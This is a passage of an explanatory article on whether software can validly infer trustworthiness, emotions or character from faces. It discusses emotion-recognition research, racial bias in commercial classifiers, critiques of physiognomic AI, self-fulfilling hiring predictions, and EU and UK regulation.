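The reason is that a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of scores, once the average has been subtracted from each. A correlation of 0.7 is an angle of 45.6°, and 0.1 is an angle of 84.3°. If the model's list is rotated from the ratings directly toward conduct, the angle between model and conduct is the difference between those two, 38.7°, which is a correlation of 0.78. If it is rotated directly away, the angle is their sum, 129.9°, which is a correlation of −0.64.

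Both extremes are unlikely, but testing the model against observers can't rule them out. The table shows how the range changes as the model agrees more closely with observers whose judgments correlate with conduct at 0.1.

| Model's correlation with observers | Possible correlation with honest conduct |
|---|---|
| 0.22 | −0.95 to 0.99 |
| 0.70 | −0.64 to 0.78 |
| 0.95 | −0.22 to 0.41 |
| 1.00 | 0.10 |

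So a developer who keeps improving the model by this test will end up with software that judges honesty as badly as the observers did.

### Trust in five centuries of portraits

In 2020, Safra, Chevallier, Grèzes and Baumard trained software to imitate people's ratings of how trustworthy faces look, and ran it on portraits dated between 1500 and 2000. The scores rose over time, which they called "suggestive of an actual shift in social trust" and linked to falling violence and the spread of democratic values.

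Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy*, object that the study by Safra's team confuses looking trustworthy with trusting or cooperative behaviour. The team later added a note to its online materials saying that the software rates only perceived trustworthiness. That description is correct, but ratings of perceived trustworthiness don't support a claim about how people in 1600 behaved.

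The software also predicted human ratings poorly. On real faces, its scores correlated with those ratings at only 0.22, so they shared about 5% of their variation. As the table above shows, we could infer almost nothing about conduct from a correlation that low, even if we knew how accurately the raters judged it. The software was trained only on computer-generated white avatars, and the raters were mostly modern Westerners, whose idea of a trustworthy face may differ from that of a Venetian in 1550. The sitters were mainly rich white men, since few others could afford a portrait.

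Spanton and Guest also found the statistics weak. Safra's team reported no main analysis to support the link with violence. The link with democracy was not significant in one set of portraits, and in the other it was no longer significant after an adjustment for the date. That adjustment matters because any two things that rose over five centuries will correlate, even if they are unrelated.

Better software might still support a smaller claim about portraits, that painters and sitters came to prefer expressions that people today find trustworthy. The software based its scores on facial muscle movements, so a growing fashion for smiling in portraits could have raised them by itself.

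### Emotions and facial movements

Emotion recognition is a better test of what can be validated, because psychologists have studied faces and feelings for almost a century. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed this research for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

Software that reports "angry" in effect makes two inferences, from pixels to a facial movement, such as lowered eyebrows, and from that movement to a feeling. Testers can check the first inference against the judgments of trained coders, who use a catalogue of visible muscle movements. Under ideal laboratory conditions, the software agreed with the coders more than 90% of the time. In a 2017 competition with everyday photographs, agreement fell below 83% for 38 algorithms. Better software can reduce this disagreement, and has probably removed much of it since.

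The second inference is harder. Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for it.

| Criterion | The question for scowls and anger | What the research shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Do angry people usually scowl? | More often than chance, but not usually |
| Specificity | Do people scowl only when angry? | Most studies don't report this |
| Generalisability | Does it hold outside the laboratory and in other cultures? | Results outside the laboratory vary, and nobody had measured spontaneous expressions in remote communities |
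| Validity | Was the person really angry? | Researchers almost never test this |

A pooled analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants examined how reliably the expected facial movements accompany an emotion. The correlation between those movements and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.32. In studies that counted how often the expected face appeared during an emotion, it appeared 19% of the time on average, and no more than 25% of the time for any one emotion.

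Barrett says people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. People also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. The accuracy of software that infers anger from a scowl depends on how often a scowling person is angry. If an office worker is angry for 5% of the day, scowls for a quarter of that time, and scowls for 5% of the rest while reading a screen, then the worker is angry for only about a fifth of the time spent scowling. The rate of scowling when not angry is invented for this example, and most studies leave it out.

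Smiles are also an unreliable sign of happiness. Psychologists long took the "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as evidence of real happiness. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

Cultures may also read the same face differently. Western textbooks label a wide-eyed, gasping face "fear", but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret it as a threat. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude as emotions that seem to have no expression of their own. Software that sorts faces into six or seven emotion categories will still assign one of them to an envious person.

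Barrett and colleagues also found a problem that more data can't remove. To test whether a scowl expresses anger, a scientist must know by some other means that the person is angry. Heart rate and sweating don't distinguish one emotion from another reliably enough, so researchers rely on the person's own report or somebody's judgement. They often then describe agreement between such judgements as accuracy. Emotion therefore falls between the last two rows of the first table. People can say what they feel, but they may misremember it or prefer not to say.

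### Evidence in favour of expressions

Cowen, Sauter, Tracy and Keltner drew a less negative conclusion in the same journal. They argued that expressions carry plenty of meaning when researchers look beyond six emotion categories and also measure the voice, head and body.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* offers evidence for this view. People in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos and reported at least 21 kinds of feeling. The average expressions a video produced predicted the average feelings people reported very accurately. Facial movements mostly had similar meanings across the cultures, though many Japanese expressions were subtler.

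This is consistent with a weak link in individuals, because averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks. Suppose one viewer's smile correlates at 0.3 with how amusing people in general find a video. If different viewers' quirks are independent, the average smile of 50 viewers will correlate at 0.91 with that general response. A film studio can therefore judge from faces whether test audiences enjoy a scene much more reliably than an employer can judge whether one applicant is nervous. Many products claim to make this kind of judgment about individuals.

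Even deliberate expressions of an emotion vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors who had responded to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. People also rated the photographs differently when they knew the scenario.

### What observers see and what people feel

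In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), a vision-language model described the emotions of people working with a robot. On a measure of how similar two descriptions are in meaning, the model scored 0.860 against outside observers' descriptions and 0.693 against the people's own. The two scores came from separate small studies, and people reported their feelings only after the robot had finished handing things over, so faulty memory may explain part of the gap. But one would also expect a gap like this if the model had learned to describe how people look rather than how they feel.

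In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), software analysed people's faces while they talked to an AI agent. When people said they had felt attentive, the software classified them as disgusted in five of only eight cases (62.5%). It also mostly classified people who felt calm as angry, disgusted or sad. The software probably mistook serious looks of concentration for negative emotions, as Barrett's remark about scowls would predict.

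A company that tests its software only against observers' judgments will miss cases where the observers are wrong. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) describes a model with 89% accuracy on one popular collection of faces and another with 66% accuracy on a second, where accuracy means agreement with the annotators' labels.

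Khan and Stinson also checked whether the expressions in these collections are natural, as they are supposed to be. They judged 40.9% of a sample of 761 pictures to be posed, for example because the picture came from a film or had a plain studio background. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks didn't rise, but people can raise their cheeks on purpose, so this test may have missed some posed smiles. A model trained on pictures of actors and stock photographs may do worse on people in everyday life.

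### Smiling faces with negative labels

Testers can sometimes show that emotion software is biased without knowing what anybody felt. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran 400 portraits of professional basketball players, all from one season, through software from Face++ and Microsoft. The players were similar in age, clothing and fitness, and all were looking at the camera.

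On average, Face++ rated Black players as twice as angry as white players, and Microsoft rated them as three times as contemptuous. Rhue's article in The Conversation, *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, compares two smiling players, Darren Collison and Gordon Hayward. Face++ gave them nearly equal smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison 27% angry and Hayward 0.13% angry.

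The two products erred in different ways. Face++ scored Black players as angrier however much they smiled. Microsoft's software showed the difference when an expression was ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as the smile widened. A Black player could therefore avoid it by smiling more, and a Black job applicant might have to do the same.

Rhue's comparison depends on the smile scores, which came from the same kind of software. If Face++ overestimated Black players' smiles, the white players matched with them would actually have been smiling more than they were, and part of the difference in anger would be real. This seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Collison and Hayward. Both products have changed since 2018, so the figures don't show how the current versions perform.

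Khan and Stinson's newer audit suggests that the problem outlasted those products. They ran two research models on a large, racially varied collection of face pictures and examined the ones labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous.

| Faces given a negative label, by race as observers saw it | Smiling | Neutral | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23% | 33% | 56% |
| Latino | 30% | 43% | 73% |
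| Black | 33% | 51% | 84% |
| Indian | 35% | 54% | 89% |

The figures don't quite show what the paper concludes, that the models are more likely to see a negative emotion in a smiling person who isn't white. They give the share of negative labels that went to smiling faces, not the share of smiling faces that got negative labels. If the collection contained fewer frowning Black people than frowning white people, smiles would make up more of the negative labels for Black people even if the models treated every smile alike. The table does show that the models were bad at recognizing negative emotions for everyone. More than half of the negative labels on white faces went to people who were smiling or had no visible expression.

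### The charge of physiognomy

Some critics think better measurement would not address the main problem. In a 2021 paper, Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson used the term "physiognomic AI" for software that infers people's character, abilities or prospects from their bodies, and argued for banning it. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) covers the argument about evidence in more detail.

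Critics say that researchers in this field treat a classifier's accuracy as proof of a theory about people. In the study of sexual orientation, researchers took high accuracy as support for a theory about hormones in the womb. In a study that compared photographs with personality questionnaires, they took it as a sign of "a potential biological basis". Accuracy can't establish either claim, because a network will use anything that predicts the label. If researchers don't state the theory, nobody tests it before a company builds a product on it.

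Some research on inferring traits from appearance is very weak. One team sorted web pictures into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" and reported 89.5% accuracy, without explaining how it had decided which label fit each person. Another tested a lie detector for job interviews on four people. One product for defence contractors supposedly detects "pedophilia", "terrorism" and "bingo playing".

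People have objected to reading character from appearance since antiquity. The Greek physician Galen complained that physiognomists collected coincidences without finding causes. In the 18th century, the German scientist Georg Lichtenberg asked whether a flat nose makes a man malicious, and whether a man would become malicious if somebody pressed his nose flat. He thought a human life depended on so many small accidents that reading character from a face must be far harder than forecasting the weather, which the academies of his day couldn't do two days ahead.

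The practice also did great harm while people believed in it. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* quotes a British report of 1898 that told teachers to look for "feeble-minded" children by asking whether a child looked "stupid or bright". Andrews and colleagues connect such ideas to American sterilisation laws and then to Nazi Germany, which sterilised more than 400,000 people against their will. On this view, making a classifier more accurate makes things worse because it gives a false theory more authority.

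Lichtenberg's argument from complexity is very strong against claims about the causes of character, but weaker against predictions that make no claim about causes. The weather, his own example, is still complicated, but forecasters now do well several days ahead. They improved partly because they found out every day whether they had been wrong. Complexity alone therefore doesn't prove that a prediction must fail. The better reason to doubt trustworthiness scores is that a company selling them may never find out which of the people it rejected were honest.

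Software can expose people's sexual orientation even if the theory behind it is wrong. Calling a method pseudoscience can also hide this risk by implying that it cannot work.

### The case for taking predictions seriously

Kosinski bases his privacy argument, described earlier, on that danger. He argues that if researchers refuse to measure what can be inferred from faces, governments and companies may still find out without the public knowing.

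This argument doesn't require construct validity, or even high accuracy for any one person, so the evidence for it is good, at least for photographs like those in the studies.

Guenzel and colleagues scored the faces of MBA graduates and treat the signal as potentially useful. An economist can reasonably use such scores to study whether looks correlate with pay.

To use inferences from appearance in hiring, an employer also has to believe that the score helps predict how a person will work and that hiring by it won't cause unjustified harm. A correlation between the score and pay can't establish this, because pay depends partly on how earlier employers reacted to the same face.

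### When a prediction makes itself true

Suppose half of all applicants have a face that recruiters like, and having such a face has nothing to do with ability. The recruiters hire half of the applicants. Ten years later, those they hired earn £80,000 and those they rejected earn £50,000. A developer then trains software on the applicants' faces and pay, and recruiters start to rely on it.

| | Hired, liked faces | Hired, other faces | Average pay, liked faces | Average pay, other faces | Correlation of face with pay |
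|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters follow their own taste | 60% | 40% | £68,000 | £62,000 | 0.2 |
| Recruiters follow the software | 80% | 20% | £74,000 | £56,000 | 0.6 |

In the first row, the software learns a real pattern in pay. In the second row, the correlation triples because employers act on the score. The developer can truthfully report that predictive validity has improved, even though the only change is that employers have become more unfair.

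Something similar can happen in court. Khan and Stinson cite research in which defendants whose faces looked less trustworthy tended to receive harsher sentences. Software that learned to predict sentences from faces would be accurate partly because it repeated the judges' prejudice, and it would become more accurate if judges consulted it.

An employer could test whether a score based on appearance predicts good work by hiring some people without looking at the score, then having someone who never sees their faces judge their work. If the score predicted the quality of that work, favouritism would be a much less likely explanation. Favouritism could still contribute, because managers and customers may treat good-looking employees better, and people who get more help produce better work. Pay, promotion and managers' ratings are the easiest outcomes to collect, but they are also the most open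 to favouritism.

### Testing each use before allowing it

Jacobs and Wallach ask developers to state what they mean by a construct and then to test whether their measurement captures it. They take no position on the field as a whole.

A company that wants to score applicants' conscientiousness from photographs would first have to define the trait, for example as keeping promises or working carefully. It would then check that different photographs of the same person get similar scores, and that the scores agree with other measures, such as reports from long-time colleagues. It would also check that the scores don't depend on irrelevant features, such as glasses or skin colour. Finally, it would test whether the scores predict missed deadlines, and study what happens to people once employers use them.

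The personality app and the video interview software described earlier fail at the easy stages, because a smile or a pair of glasses changed their scores. This approach is very practical because it can reveal such problems without a theory of character. It also allows each inference to be judged separately. Age estimation can pass for one use and fail for another, depending on the age limit and the consequences of a mistake.

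Still, tests can't establish what a word should mean. Jacobs and Wallach say that people who seem to be arguing about which fairness formula to use often disagree about what fairness is. People also mean different things by trustworthiness, such as repaying a bank loan or keeping a friend's secrets. A company could choose whichever meaning its software predicts best, pass the tests, and then advertise the result as a score for trustworthiness in general.

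Software can also do terrible harm when it measures something correctly, as the search for Uyghurs shows. Jacobs and Wallach include the consequences of using a measurement in what should be examined, but this helps only if the examiner cares about the people being measured and has the power to prevent its use. A ban may therefore be better than a test when the likely users are police in a dictatorship.

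For judgments of character, this approach currently leads to almost the same conclusion as that of the critics of physiognomy, since no product described here has passed the tests. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone should keep trying to infer character from appearance. The critics can point to two centuries of failure. Their opponents can reply that requiring products to pass demanding tests would keep bad ones off the market without forbidding research that might show what people's photographs expose about them.

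### What Microsoft and the EU decided

Microsoft once sold software that reported eight emotional states. Barrett and colleagues noted that the company told customers these states were "cross-culturally and universally communicated" by particular expressions. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would stop selling the software. It gave reasons similar to those of Barrett and colleagues: experts disagreed about how to define emotions, and inferences might not carry over between regions and groups of people.

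At the same time, Microsoft withdrew tools that estimated age and gender or detected smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. New customers lost access at once and existing ones a year later. Lack of validity can't explain every withdrawal, because anyone can check whether a person has facial hair. Microsoft was also worried about stereotyping and discrimination. It kept some of these functions for controlled uses, such as an app that describes the world to blind people. Customers can now put similar questions to a general-purpose model instead.

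The EU's AI Act turned some of these doubts into law. Its preamble lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as shortcomings of emotion recognition, which correspond to three of Barrett's four criteria. The Act bans inferring emotions from faces or other bodily data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act also bans software that uses such data to sort individuals by their sexual orientation or sex life, their race, their politics, their religion or philosophy, or whether they belong to a trade union. A separate rule bans using only a profile or personality assessment to predict that someone will commit a crime. Companies that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

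The Act's bans have large exceptions. Shops and advertisers may still use emotion recognition, though the Act classes it as high-risk and requires them to tell people about it. The ban on sorting people has an exception for some police work and doesn't mention gender, age or personality. The Act counts inferring happiness as emotion recognition, but not detecting a smile. The research supports this distinction, but a company could sell employers a "smile score" and leave them to infer happiness from it.

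Lawmakers banned software that infers emotions in the workplace mostly because it doesn't work, but the ban on inferring sexual orientation makes more sense as protection against software that works at least a little.

### The British plan

In December 2025, the British government asked the public which technologies a new law on police surveillance should cover. One question was about "inferential" technology, which analyses the body and its movements to infer things such as emotions or actions. Another was about software that recognises clothing and belongings.

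The claims in the first category differ in how easily they can be checked. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Biometrics consultation response Jan 26* (2026), the government's examples included lie detector tests and cameras meant to detect people who have collapsed. An officer can find out within minutes whether someone has collapsed by going to look, but nobody may ever learn whether a man on camera was angry or lying.

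Privacy International's *Response to the UK Home Office consultation on facial recognition technology* lists police use of inferential technologies among the uses that the law should prohibit. Liberty, another campaign group, complained that the government had not asked whether police should use these technologies at all.

The government answered on 4 November 2026. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to monitor and enforce standards. It says this body could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Businesses will get a separate code. The rules are to go into the Police Reform Bill, which would apply in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks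 Oversight Details* (2026).

The plan requires independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. That rule is sensible for face matching, where the correct answer is known, but it would not be enough for software that infers emotions or intentions. Software that guessed intentions at random would pass these tests because it would be wrong equally often for every group.

Two weeks later, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who now oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked who would decide whether each application works and is acceptable, how necessity and proportionality would be tested, and whether the new body would have enough money. Until the government publishes the bill, it is unclear whether anyone will have to show that an inference is valid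 before police use it.

### What people think software should infer

The public draws some of these distinctions too. *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces*, by Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues (2022), reports a survey of 3,745 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs. Half of the survey's scenarios involved choosing advertisements and half involved hiring.

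Respondents rejected inferences about traits such as intelligence, trustworthiness and likability for both advertising and hiring. Most accepted software that infers gender, skin colour or emotional expression to choose advertisements, but not to choose employees. Respondents gave similar answers whether the researchers asked if an inference was "fair", "reasonable" or "responsible".

The researchers also collected 29,760 written explanations, about eight per person. Some respondents asked whether a face contains enough evidence for the inference. Others asked whether making the inference would do good or harm. The answers can differ. A respondent might agree that software can detect someone's skin colour but think it irrelevant to a job, or might accept a doubtful inference because it seemed useful.

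The sample wasn't representative, since the researchers deliberately chose workers who label many of the pictures used to train such software. Answers about imaginary scenarios may also differ from what people tolerate in practice. Still, EU law on emotion recognition ended up close to the respondents' view, banning it at work and allowing it in advertising. But respondents objected to software that judges personality even when it was used only for advertising, while the EU has left most such software legal.
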